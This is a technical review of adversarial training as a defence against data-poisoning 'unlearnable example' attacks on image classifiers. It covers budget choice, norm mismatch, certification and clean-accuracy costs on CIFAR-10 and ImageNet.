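Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and small images. Fowl and colleagues attacked the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. However, they tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. They expected it to work less well on ImageNet, where it has significant drawbacks even on clean data. Qin and colleagues likewise left adversarial training out of their main comparisons on CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 100-class ImageNet subset. They report that they have since added two vision transformers to the benchmark, which makes it easier to test the defence on such networks.

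More recent work still supports the basic result on CIFAR-10. For example, Zhu and colleagues measured a half-point drop for error-minimising noise in 2026. But defenders now have strong alternatives. In tests by Qin and colleagues, compressing the images as JPEGs before standard training did better than adversarial training against six of nine attacks. UEraser-Max, which makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, did better than adversarial training against eight.

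*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes adversarial training as only partially effective but does not test it. Dang, Sura and Xiong trained ResNet-18 with UEraser on CIFAR-10 under six attacks and got accuracies between 83.88% and 90.21%. Augmentation methods such as UEraser have no guarantee like Theorem 1, and an attacker who knows which augmentations the defender will use can try to design perturbations that survive them.

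## Choosing the defence budget

Theorem 1 requires a defence budget at least as large as the attack budget. In most of the experiments described so far, the two were equal because the same researchers chose both. A real defender has to guess how far the attacker perturbed the images, and in which norm.

### Below, equal to and above the attack budget

If the defence budget r is smaller than the attack budget ε, the bound doesn't apply, because the clean image can lie outside the ball of radius r around the poisoned one. The correction for a few images moved farther than r doesn't help if the attacker moves every image by the full ε. Training with a smaller budget may still work, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

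At r = ε, the ball is the smallest one certain to contain the clean picture. With a larger budget, the bound still holds but gets looser and eventually becomes useless. For example, under the ℓ∞ norm, with colour values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 puts a plain mid-grey image inside the ball around every picture. A classifier can give only one answer for that image, so with ten equally common classes its adversarial error is at least 90%.

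The training radius can differ from the radius in the bound because the theorem holds for any classifier. A defender can train at 4/255 and then measure the adversarial error on the received data at 8/255. If that error is low, it would be good evidence of low clean error against any attack up to 8/255, although PGD can miss the worst point. A high adversarial error would not show whether the clean error is high or low.

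### What the sweeps found

In 2021 Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fixing the attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and varying the defence budget. The best defence budget was about 0.4 against the class-wide attacks P3 and P4, and about 0.25 against P1 and P2, which perturb each picture separately. Against class-wide random noise (P5), a budget of about 0.1 was enough to undo much of the damage. Setting the budget too high reduced accuracy slightly, while setting it too low left the attack working. These values are rough because they come from single runs.

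In a broader comparison in 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested an ℓ∞ defence against ten attacks. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for each defence budget. The standard attack budget was 8/255. MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own mutual-information attack.

| Attack | Standard training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
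| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Fowl and colleagues' attack | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Transferable noise (TUE) | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 | 84.10 |
| Game-theoretic noise (GUE) | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| Robust error-minimising noise (REM) | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
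| Stable error-minimising noise (SEM) | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| ENTF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

For eight of the ten attacks, some budget below 8/255 gave better accuracy than 8/255. But setting the budget too low reduces accuracy much more than setting it too high. Against the attack by Fowl and colleagues, accuracy at 8/255 is about five points lower than at 4/255, the best budget tested. Against SEM, accuracy at 4/255 is 57 points lower than at 6/255.

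A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might therefore compare the worst result in each column, which is about 17% at a defence budget of 2/255, 30% at 4/255, 46% at 6/255 and 71% at 8/255. On this evidence, matching the attack budget is the cautious choice, even though a smaller budget usually does better.

ENTF is the exception. It hardly affects standard training but does more damage as the defence budget grows, so a larger budget is not always safer.

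### Why a smaller budget can be enough

The theorem's condition has to cover every attack and every classifier, so a smaller defence budget can defeat a particular attack. In the Gaussian example, a defence budget half the size of the attack budget was enough against the reversal attack, because each weak feature's genuine signal η cancelled part of the perturbation and left only ε − η for the defence to remove.

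This fits the result for P1, whose best defence budget was half the attack budget. It doesn't fit P2, which strengthens helpful patterns. For P2, the best budget in the Gaussian model is very slightly above ε.

The rest of the explanation is probably that a larger defence budget reduces accuracy. With no attack, each extra 2/255 of budget lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Protection often improves sharply over a small increase in budget: accuracy under the attack by Fowl and colleagues jumped from 22% to 88% between 2/255 and 4/255. Once an attack has stopped working, a larger budget only lowers accuracy. The best budget is then roughly the smallest one that defeats the attack, and a milder attack such as P2 leaves less to gain from a larger budget.

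Random noise may be easy to defeat because a network can only detect it by responding strongly to fine differences between neighbouring pixels. Even a small adversarial perturbation can exploit that sensitivity, so adversarial training soon discourages it. Nobody has tested this explanation in the sweep.

### Attacks that plan for the defence

REM and SEM needed larger defence budgets because their designers expected adversarial training. REM builds a simulated defender into the attack. Leaving out the random image transformations that it also uses, the attacker solves

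$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta_i'\|\le r_0}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here δᵢ is the attacker's noise, δᵢ′ is the simulated defender's perturbation and r₀ is the defence budget that the attacker expects. The attacker looks for noise that keeps the loss low even when the simulated defender chooses the perturbation that raises it most. A network that trains adversarially at r₀ can still fit the data by relying on this noise.

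The attacker can't usefully set r₀ as high as ε, because the simulated defender could then choose δᵢ′ = −δᵢ and restore the clean picture. As in the one-point argument, no noise could then push the simulated loss below the loss on that picture. As r₀ approaches ε, the simulated defender can cancel more of the noise.

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, tested REM noise made with ε = 8/255 and r₀ = 4/255. Adversarial training reached 48.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and 78.71% with 8/255. Zhu and colleagues found a larger difference, from 39.45% to 85.99%.

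Zhu and colleagues conclude that REM and SEM work only when the defence budget is less than half the attack budget. The limit is slightly higher in their results, because both attacks were still very damaging at exactly half, while accuracy was back above 80% at three quarters. The rule also applies only to these two attacks. MI-UE held accuracy to 45.55% at three quarters of the attack budget, and accuracy was still rising at 8/255, the largest defence budget tested in that table.

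### The shape of the ball

A defender who picks the wrong norm may need a much larger budget to keep the guarantee. For an image with d colour values, any perturbation δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 defender needs a budget of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. An ℓ∞ defender needs a budget of 0.5 to cover every ℓ2 attack of 0.5, because the attacker could put the whole perturbation on one colour value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform mid-grey image.

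In practice, a mismatched norm often works. Sadasivan and colleagues also trained on the REM data with an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, less than half of what the guarantee requires, and reached 79.65% accuracy. Autoregressive noise is an ℓ2 attack, yet an ℓ∞ defence of only 2/255 brought accuracy to 92.45%. These attacks spread their changes over the whole picture, so they are far from the worst case in the inequality. The one-pixel attack is close to that worst case, which is why ℓ∞ training failed against it in Qin and colleagues' benchmark. The ℓ0 distance, which counts changed pixels, suits this attack better. Theorem 1 covers this distance too, so a defender could train against the worst single-pixel change instead.

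The effect of shape is clearest in MNIST-CIFAR, a set of images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) concluded from experiments that adversarial training does not stop networks from relying on the simplest feature.

Tao and colleagues argue that the fault lay in the ball. Instead of letting every colour value move by up to 0.3, they used a distance that treats the digit half x_m and the photograph half x_c differently:

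$$\|x_m-x_m'\|_\infty+\infty\cdot\|x_c-x_c'\|_\infty\;\le\;1$$

The infinite factor prevents any change to the photograph, and the limit of 1 allows any change to the digit half. The table gives accuracy with the digits intact and then randomised, where guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Standard training | Uniform ball of 0.3 | Ball covering the digit half |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9 / 49.1 | 100.0 / 51.6 | 91.3 / 91.2 |
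| ResNet-50 | 100.0 / 48.9 | 99.9 / 49.2 | 89.7 / 88.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0 / 48.8 | 100.0 / 49.2 | 91.5 / 90.8 |

The uniform ball probably made the photograph harder to use than the digit. A change of 0.3 leaves a white digit on a black background legible. In the photograph, the same change shifts every colour value by 76 levels out of 255, which is enough to hide much of what distinguishes a car from a truck.

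The theorem also explains the failure. If the image with a random digit is the clean one and the matching digit is the attacker's perturbation, the attacker has changed some colour values by nearly 1, so a uniform ball of radius 0.3 is well below the attack budget. A uniform ball of radius 1 would be large enough, but it would contain every possible image. The ball that Tao and colleagues chose contains the clean image and allows no changes to the photograph.

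The defence lowered accuracy by eight to ten points when the digits were intact. Some of that drop reflects the harder task of classifying the photographs, since Shah and colleagues' GoogLeNet, a different architecture, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. A defender who knows that the top half of every image is misleading could instead crop it off.

### Attacks outside the usual norms

Some attackers don't limit their changes by a norm. CUDA, an attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, blurs each picture with a small filter generated randomly for its class, so the network learns to recognise the blur instead of the object. After training on CUDA-altered CIFAR-10 data, clean accuracy was 18.48% with standard training, 44.40% with ℓ∞ adversarial training and 51.14% with ℓ2. Standard training on clean data reached 94.66%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ℓ2 defence reached only 20.58%,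 compared with 40.08% for ℓ∞.

Blurring changes a picture most along its edges, where neighbouring pixel values differ a lot, and the total change is large. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) found that the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations in CUDA was at least 3.8 times that in the other datasets it measured. A norm ball big enough to contain the unblurred picture would also contain many images unrelated to blurring.

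A better-shaped ball would contain only pictures that differ by a plausible filter. Sadasivan and colleagues tried something close to this, with a defender that searched for class-wide filters to undo the blur while maximising the loss. This did not break the attack at the blur strength they recommend or at a stronger one, so knowing the kind of perturbation doesn't ensure success. According to *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), other defenders have done better, including with a 2025 defence that counters convolution-based attacks with random matrix transformations.

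The attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues adds ℓ∞ noise to each picture and shifts its red, green and blue channels by fixed amounts that depend on the class. Measures of visual similarity, not a norm, limit the colour shift. A defender could in principle search over both the noise and the shift, since the shift adds only three numbers per picture. To cover both with an ordinary ℓ∞ ball, the defender would need a radius as large as the noise limit plus the largest shift, which would allow every colour value to change by that much independently.

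### When the budget is unknown

No published procedure settles the choice for a defender who knows neither the norm nor the budget, but the experiments suggest a reasonable one:

1. Collect a small set of clean, correctly labelled images from a source that the attacker could not have touched. A thousand is enough to see whether an attack is working. Keep some of them back for the final test, because the best of a dozen networks will look slightly better than it is on the images used to pick it.
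2. Train a network in the standard way and compare its accuracy on held-out received data with its accuracy on the trusted images. A score of 99% on the first and 20% on the second strongly suggests an attack. A gap of a few points could just mean that the two sources differ. Keep this network as a candidate, since it would be the best choice against an attack like ENTF.
3. Look for originals. If even a few dozen of the received pictures also exist elsewhere in unaltered form, subtracting one version from the other reveals the perturbation. Changes that keep stopping at the same number of levels point to an ℓ∞ limit, a single altered pixel to ℓ0, and changes concentrated along edges to blurring.
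4. Without originals, start with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Then try 4/255 and 12/255, and a few ℓ2 budgets such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
5. Choose the network that does best on the trusted images, checking each class separately. If the best budget is the largest one tried, go higher.
6. Measure the chosen network's adversarial error on held-out received data at the largest attack budget that seems plausible.

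A budget is probably too small if the network still does far better on received data than on trusted images, or if the next budget up raises accuracy on the trusted images by tens of points. It is probably too large if that accuracy falls by a couple of points with each increase. An adversarial loss that hardly falls during training also suggests that the budget is too large. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, so a loss stuck near that value means the network has learned almost nothing it can use throughout the ball.

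Accuracy measured on a thousand trusted images has a margin of error of about two points, which is roughly the accuracy lost by moving the budget by 2/255, so it can't reliably distinguish budgets that close together. If two budgets score within that margin, the larger one is usually safer, because a defender loses much more by setting the budget too low than too high.

The search also takes a lot of compute. Adversarial training takes about eight times as much compute per network as standard training, so trying six budgets in each of two norms would take about as much as 96 standard runs. A defender with no trusted images can't select a budget this way, and can base the choice on little more than the largest change that would have escaped notice.

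If the model must also withstand test-time attacks as large as the training perturbations, Tao and colleagues recommended in 2022 a defence budget about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attack budget, which is less than the factor of two that is always sufficient. On CIFAR-10 data with hypocritical perturbations of 8/255, raising the defence budget from 8/255 to 14/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 13 points, to 48.63%, but lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, to 80.00%.

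## When the bound holds and accuracy still falls

A defender can match the attack budget, train adversarially and still get a poor classifier. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which only guarantees that clean risk is no greater than the adversarial risk on the perturbed data, and that adversarial risk may be large.

Under the 0–1 loss, that adversarial risk has two parts. Suppose the defence budget r is at least ε. Any image that the model misclassifies in its clean form then counts as an adversarial error too, so

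$$R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D;r)=R(f,D)+\Pr\big[f(x)=y,\ \text{but } f(x')\neq y\ \text{for some } x'\text{ within } r\text{ of }\hat x\big]$$

The second part counts fragile images, which the model gets right in their clean form but wrong somewhere else in the ball. It equals the amount by which the bound overstates clean risk. The defender can estimate the total but can't tell how much comes from each part without the clean images.

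Adversarial training minimises adversarial risk, which counts both misclassified and fragile images, so it can lower clean accuracy. Suppose one network misclassifies 10% of clean images and is fragile on another 50%, while a second misclassifies 25% and is fragile on another 20%. The second network is better by the training objective, because its adversarial risk is 45% instead of 60%, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes on clean images.

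Real networks are fragile on many images. The ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 in 2022 was fragile on at least 35% of the images and had an adversarial error of at least 53%. If a network had the same adversarial error on perturbed data, the theorem would guarantee a clean accuracy of only 47%. The accuracies above 80% in most experiments are therefore much better than the theorem guarantees, and an attack that lowered them to 50% would not contradict it.

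### What can go wrong, and what the defender sees

Some perturbed images with different labels may be within 2r of each other, in which case no classifier can be robust on all of them. The defender can search for these conflicting pairs, since CIFAR-10 has only about 1.1 billion pairs of training images with different labels. If the defender finds M conflicting pairs that share no images, every classifier must make at least M adversarial errors on the training set. If there are no conflicting pairs, some classifier makes no adversarial errors on the training set, although a network of practical size may not be able to represent it.

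If the adversarial loss stays high without any conflicts, that suggests a problem with the network or the training. The defender can try a larger network, a longer schedule or a different learning rate. If the loss then falls, the earlier run had missed the minimum. If nothing helps, the cause remains uncertain, because in practice the defender can show that a better network exists only by finding one.

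The adversarial loss may also look low because the search for bad perturbations is too weak. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) compared ten-step PGD with single-step FGSM. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training on error-minimising noise of 8/255.

| Search | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10.00 | 10.57 | 23.70 | 70.78 | 71.04 |
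| Ten steps | 10.13 | 69.92 | 76.53 | 72.13 | 67.23 |

At a defence budget of 6/255, the weaker search lowered accuracy by almost 53 points, probably because a network trained against a single step can learn to make that step harmless while still misclassifying other points in the ball. A defender would then see a low one-step loss during training and a much higher loss after running more steps against the finished network. Zhu, Yu and Gao conclude that defenders don't need a stronger search than FGSM. Their results support this at 8/255 for two of the three attacks they tested, but against robust error-minimising noise (REM), accuracy was 65.07% with a single step and 72.19% with ten.

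Finally, the network may overfit. If its adversarial loss on the training images is low, it classifies their clean versions correctly, and any remaining clean error comes from the generalisation gap. In the same paper, Zhu, Yu and Gao tested ten-step adversarial training at 8/255 on three attacks. Accuracy was between 72.13% and 72.65% without the usual random cropping and mirroring, and between 80.73% and 84.00% with them. The ball contains the clean image either way, so most of the difference probably comes from generalisation. A defender whose network overfits would see a much higher adversarial loss on held-out images than on training images. Tao and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the defence relies on generalisation.

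### Can an attacker make the adversarial examples linearly separable?

Zhu, Yu and Gao restate Theorem 1 in their appendix, but they also prove results that they take to show how adversarial training can fail. Adversarial training can only train on points within r of the perturbed training images. They prove that an attacker with a large enough budget can make the set of all these points linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every point correctly.

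A network can then reach a low adversarial loss by learning a linear pattern unrelated to the objects in the photographs. Zhu, Yu and Gao argue that such a network will behave much like a linear model, and linear models classify photographs poorly. As evidence, they blended pairs of images and compared the network's output on each blend with the same blend of its outputs on the two original images. For a linear model, the two results would be equal. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 after training on error-minimising noise and 0.0189 after training on clean data.

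Both results are consistent with Theorem 1 because they give the attacker a larger budget than the defender. In one, the attack budget is up to four times the defence budget. In the other, it is r + s, where s is large enough that a class-wide pattern of size s makes the dataset linearly separable. The attacker adds a pattern of size r + s to each class. The defender's search can cancel at most r of it in each colour value, so at least s remains and still identifies the class.

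When the budgets are equal, s is zero and nothing needs to remain. This kind of failure is then impossible on CIFAR-10, because the set of points within r of the perturbed images includes every clean training image. A linear classifier that separated the whole set would also separate the clean images, but the one that Zhu, Yu and Gao trained on clean CIFAR-10 could fit only 46.53% of the labels. Their tests at matched budgets of 8/255 also favour the defence, with five forms of adversarial training reaching between 78.58% and 85.78% accuracy against five attacks.

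The factor-of-four result also applies to fewer cases than their discussion suggests. For N training images with d colour values and C classes, it requires

$$e^{-dr^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2NC}$$

CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, so r must be at least 0.19, or about 48 levels out of 255. The attack budget in the theorem is then more than 190 levels. The theorem therefore does not cover a defence budget of 2/255 against attacks of 8/255, although Zhu, Yu and Gao use it to explain why that defence fails. The defence did fail in their experiments, where accuracy stayed below 30%.

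They also found, more usefully in practice, that a random class-wide pattern of 8/255 let a linear classifier fit 49,963 of the 50,000 training labels. An attack of 16/255 might therefore come close to defeating a defence of 8/255. But, as with autoregressive noise, an attack doesn't need linear separability to succeed. A linear classifier could fit only 78.49% of the labels in the REM data, yet REM held accuracy to 46.01% against a defence budget of 4/255, while two attacks whose data were almost perfectly separable left accuracy at about 70%.

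### Attacks that do damage at the matched budget

Theorem 1 proves less than Zhu, Yu and Gao say it does. They describe it as a proof that attacks fail once the defence budget is at least as large as the attack budget, but some attacks do considerable damage when the two budgets are equal.

Wen and colleagues published an attack in the 2023 paper "Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?" Zhu and colleagues list it as ENTF in their 2026 comparison of defence budgets, where adversarial training at the matched budget reached about 76% accuracy against it. Zhu, Yu and Gao report 73.61% for the same attack and defence.

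Accuracy on both ENTF data and clean data falls as the defence budget rises. In the 2026 comparison, the attack lowers accuracy by 2.5 points under standard training, 10.6 points at a defence budget of 2/255, 11.8 at 4/255, 10.7 at 6/255 and 9.4 at 8/255. Most of the damage therefore appears as soon as the defender trains adversarially, and the further decline in accuracy is what a larger budget usually causes.

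In terms of the bound, ENTF most likely raises the adversarial risk on the perturbed data, not the generalisation gap. The images still contain the information needed to classify clean photographs, since standard training on them with strong data augmentation reached 90.84% accuracy in tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao. Classifying every point in each ball correctly seems to have become harder. A high adversarial loss on the training images would support this explanation, while a low one would suggest overfitting, but neither paper reports that loss.

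MI-UE, the mutual-information attack, does even more damage, lowering accuracy by 14.5 points at the matched budget. Again, the information is still there, since Zhu and colleagues got 86.18% accuracy from the same data with AVA, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the images before training.

The other eight attacks in the comparison changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +0.9 points relative to clean data. One of them is REM, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues write "defeated" adversarial training as a defence. The comparison of budgets showed that REM does this only when the defender's budget is too small.

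### The Bayes-error attack

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) claim provable unlearnability for a newer attack. It chooses perturbations that raise an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a distribution. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. Standard training on the perturbed data gave 28.12% accuracy, and PGD adversarial training gave 74.5%.

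Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe this last result as "21.5% lower than training on original examples", apparently compared with standard training. If the figure means percentage points, the baseline is 96.0%. But they use relative percentages elsewhere, for example calling the fall from 95.12% to 69.68% a 27% drop. If the 21.5% is also relative, the baseline is 94.9%, almost the same as the 95.04% and 95.12% they report for standard training on clean data.

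The difference therefore includes the accuracy that adversarial training normally loses. The paper gives no figure for adversarial training on clean data, but in two other papers it reached about 85% at 8/255 with the same architecture. If it would have done the same in this setup, the normal loss accounts for about 10 of the roughly 20 points, and the attack accounts for the rest. This split is rough, because results vary between training setups and this paper does not state the defence budget. On this estimate, the attack would be about as damaging as ENTF and less damaging than MI-UE.

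The paper's proof is narrower than its title suggests, because it shows only that the attacker's search never lowers the estimated Bayes error when the steps are small enough. For photographs, Zhang, Sun and colleagues compute this estimate from ResNet-18 features, so it may differ from the images' true Bayes error.

Even if 24.53% were the true Bayes error on the perturbed distribution, it would not limit accuracy on clean images, which come from a different distribution. The closeness of 74.5% to 100% minus 24.53% is a coincidence. A Bayes error of 24.53% would weaken the bound, however, because every classifier would have at least that much adversarial risk on the perturbed data, so Theorem 1 could never guarantee a clean accuracy above 75.47%.

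The attack is also unusual because it works even when part of the training data is clean. Standard training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed other half lowered this to 69.68%. The attacks that Liu and colleagues tested did little harm when half the data was perturbed.

### Why a certificate is a bound and a PGD estimate is not

When PGD finds no misclassified point in a ball, there may still be one, and it could be the clean image itself.

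A certification method works from the other direction and proves that no such point exists. One of the simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range that each colour value can take, x̂ ± r, and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a unit that computes w·x + b, the range is

$$w\cdot\hat x+b\;\pm\;r\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the model is correct throughout the ball.

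These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range of −2 to 2 because it ignores the fact that the two outputs are equal. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

The certified error is the fraction of images for which the method fails to prove that the model is correct. For any set of perturbed images and any r ≥ ε,

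$$\text{PGD error}\;\le\;\text{adversarial error}\;\le\;\text{certified error},\qquad \text{clean error}\;\le\;\text{adversarial error}$$

Here the clean error is the error on the originals of the same images. It is never more than the certified error, but it can be higher or lower than the PGD error. Suppose the defender has 1,000 perturbed images, PGD finds errors on 300, and the method certifies 450. The model misclassifies at most 550 of the originals. That number could exceed the 300 errors PGD found, because the model might also misclassify the originals of some of the 250 unresolved images.

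Ordinary adversarial training often produces networks with very loose certificates. Certified training improves these certificates by using the computed limit as the training loss. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training to get a better guarantee. In 2023, Zhu, Yu and Gao still described certified defences against unlearnable examples as future work.

### Checking a trained model

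A defender without clean data could check a model as follows:

1. Train a small two-layer network on the received data and see how well it fits. In tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao, such a network fitted 57.33% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10 and at least 78% in 17 of 18 attacked versions. A very good fit is a warning, but some clean datasets are also easy, so the defender needs a comparison with similar data. The test says nothing about how accurate the final model will be.
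2. Set aside a held-out set, and do not use it for training, early stopping or choosing the budget.
3. Train the model, then measure its adversarial loss on the training images with more search steps and several random starting points. If this loss is high, look for conflicting pairs and try a larger network.
4. Run the same search on the held-out images. If the PGD error is already 60%, no certificate at that radius can guarantee more than 40% accuracy on their originals, so there is little point in computing one.
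5. Otherwise, compute the certified error on the held-out images at the largest attack budget that seems plausible. This is an upper limit on the error on their originals. Compute it for each class too.
6. Add a margin for sampling error to extend the result to new images.

For m held-out images with certified error c, the held-out guarantee described earlier takes this form, with probability at least 1 − α:

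$$R(f,D)\;\le\;c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 held-out images and 1.2 points for 10,000. A defender who also uses the 10,000 images to choose among twelve networks should replace α with α/12, which raises the margin to 1.7 points.

The model must be independent of the held-out originals, and a random split does not ensure this if the attacker saw the whole dataset first. For example, Tao and colleagues computed P1 to P4 with a classifier trained on the full clean training set. If a defender later held out some of those images, the originals of those images would already have influenced the perturbations of the rest, and through them the model. One photograph among 50,000 probably has very little influence on the classifier. But an attacker who expected the check could try to make the model more accurate on images in the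 dataset than on new ones. The certified error would then still bound the error on the held-out originals, but not on new images.

The attacker may, however, use the training data or even the finished model to perturb the held-out images, because the certificate covers every change within the budget. Only the training perturbations have to be independent of the held-out originals. The defender can therefore use images collected after the attacker fixed the training data, even if the same attacker perturbs them later. The new images must still be a fair sample from D, so the attacker must not be able to choose which ones the defender receives.

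None of this is necessary if the defender can get new, unperturbed labelled images, because the error rate on them measures clean risk directly.

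## The cost in clean accuracy and when to pay it

Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy when nobody has attacked the training data. When Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 94.62% with standard training and 85.18% with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. FAT, the best of the variants they tried, reached 87.43%. The 9.44-point loss with PGD raised the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images from 538 to 1,482. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar loss of 9.35 points in 2026 with the same architecture, dataset and perturbation budget.

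A defender who cares only about clean accuracy also loses some of it to gain robustness they don't otherwise need. The model has to classify every point in the ball around each image correctly, even though only the clean image matters to this defender. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy makes adversarial training less practical where test-time attacks are rare and high accuracy is essential. A defender who also expects test-time attacks gets more in return for the lost accuracy.

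### Why the cost arises

Adversarial training discourages a network from using any feature that a perturbation within the budget can reverse, including features that help on clean images. In the Gaussian example, this lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a similar model and concluded that the trade-off is inherent, not a by-product of poor training, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*, a study of the drawbacks of robustness.

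Yang and colleagues disputed this in 2020. They argued that images from different classes in the common datasets are more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so the balls of allowed perturbations around them don't overlap and some classifier can be both accurate and robust. On this view, accuracy falls because current training methods don't find such a classifier, or because the networks they find generalise badly.

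The two arguments concern different kinds of data. In the Gaussian model the classes overlap, so the learner needs all the evidence it can get, including fragile features. Photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap, and a person can tell them apart without using faint texture. This favours Yang and colleagues on what is possible in principle. A small loss of clean accuracy may still be unavoidable at 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some of the perturbed images also fool people. But a defender can't use a classifier that exists only in principle, so the robust networks that people have trained are a better guide to how much clean accuracy would be lost.

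### What robust models cost now

Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with standard models. The fairest comparison uses the same architecture for both, so the table includes only the models for which Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for exactly that architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models compared | Average change in clean accuracy (points) | Range |
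|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.92 | −15.76 to −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | −4.04 | −6.95 to −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | −13.96 | −21.52 to −6.90 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −20.51 to +0.39 |

The standard accuracies come from other people's training runs, so differences in training could account for a point or two of the gap and may explain why one ImageNet model seems to gain accuracy. The ImageNet budget is also only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so a defender who needed 8/255 on ImageNet would probably lose more accuracy.

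The best robust models do much better on clean images than an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 2021. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, a very large network, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best standard model of any kind. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those from 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress.

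Some of this improvement relies on data that a defender against delusive attacks may not have. Of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, 26.5% used additional training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also attributes recent gains to large amounts of high-quality synthetic images. The generator of those images has to learn from real ones, and if the defender has only perturbed images, it may reproduce the perturbation. A defender who has clean images can use them in ways that take less computation than training a generator.

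Another way to recover accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with a standard one. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest clean accuracy, about 95%, does this. The combination fails on perturbed training data for a similar reason, since the standard classifier would learn the attacker's pattern.

The ImageNet figures are more encouraging because 29 of the 30 models used no additional data. Better architectures and training methods probably explain most of the rise, and a defender who has only perturbed images can use both.

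### Computing time and uneven accuracy

Each step of the PGD search needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. A search with K steps therefore multiplies the computation per update by about K + 1, which is eight for the seven steps that Tao and colleagues used. A single-step search only doubles the computation but is less reliable.

Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. Zhu and colleagues ran standard training for 200 epochs and adversarial training for only 100, which halves the ratio between their total training times. The extra hours hardly matter for a small network on CIFAR-10, but if standard training takes a month, an eightfold increase could rule out the defence whatever the accuracy.

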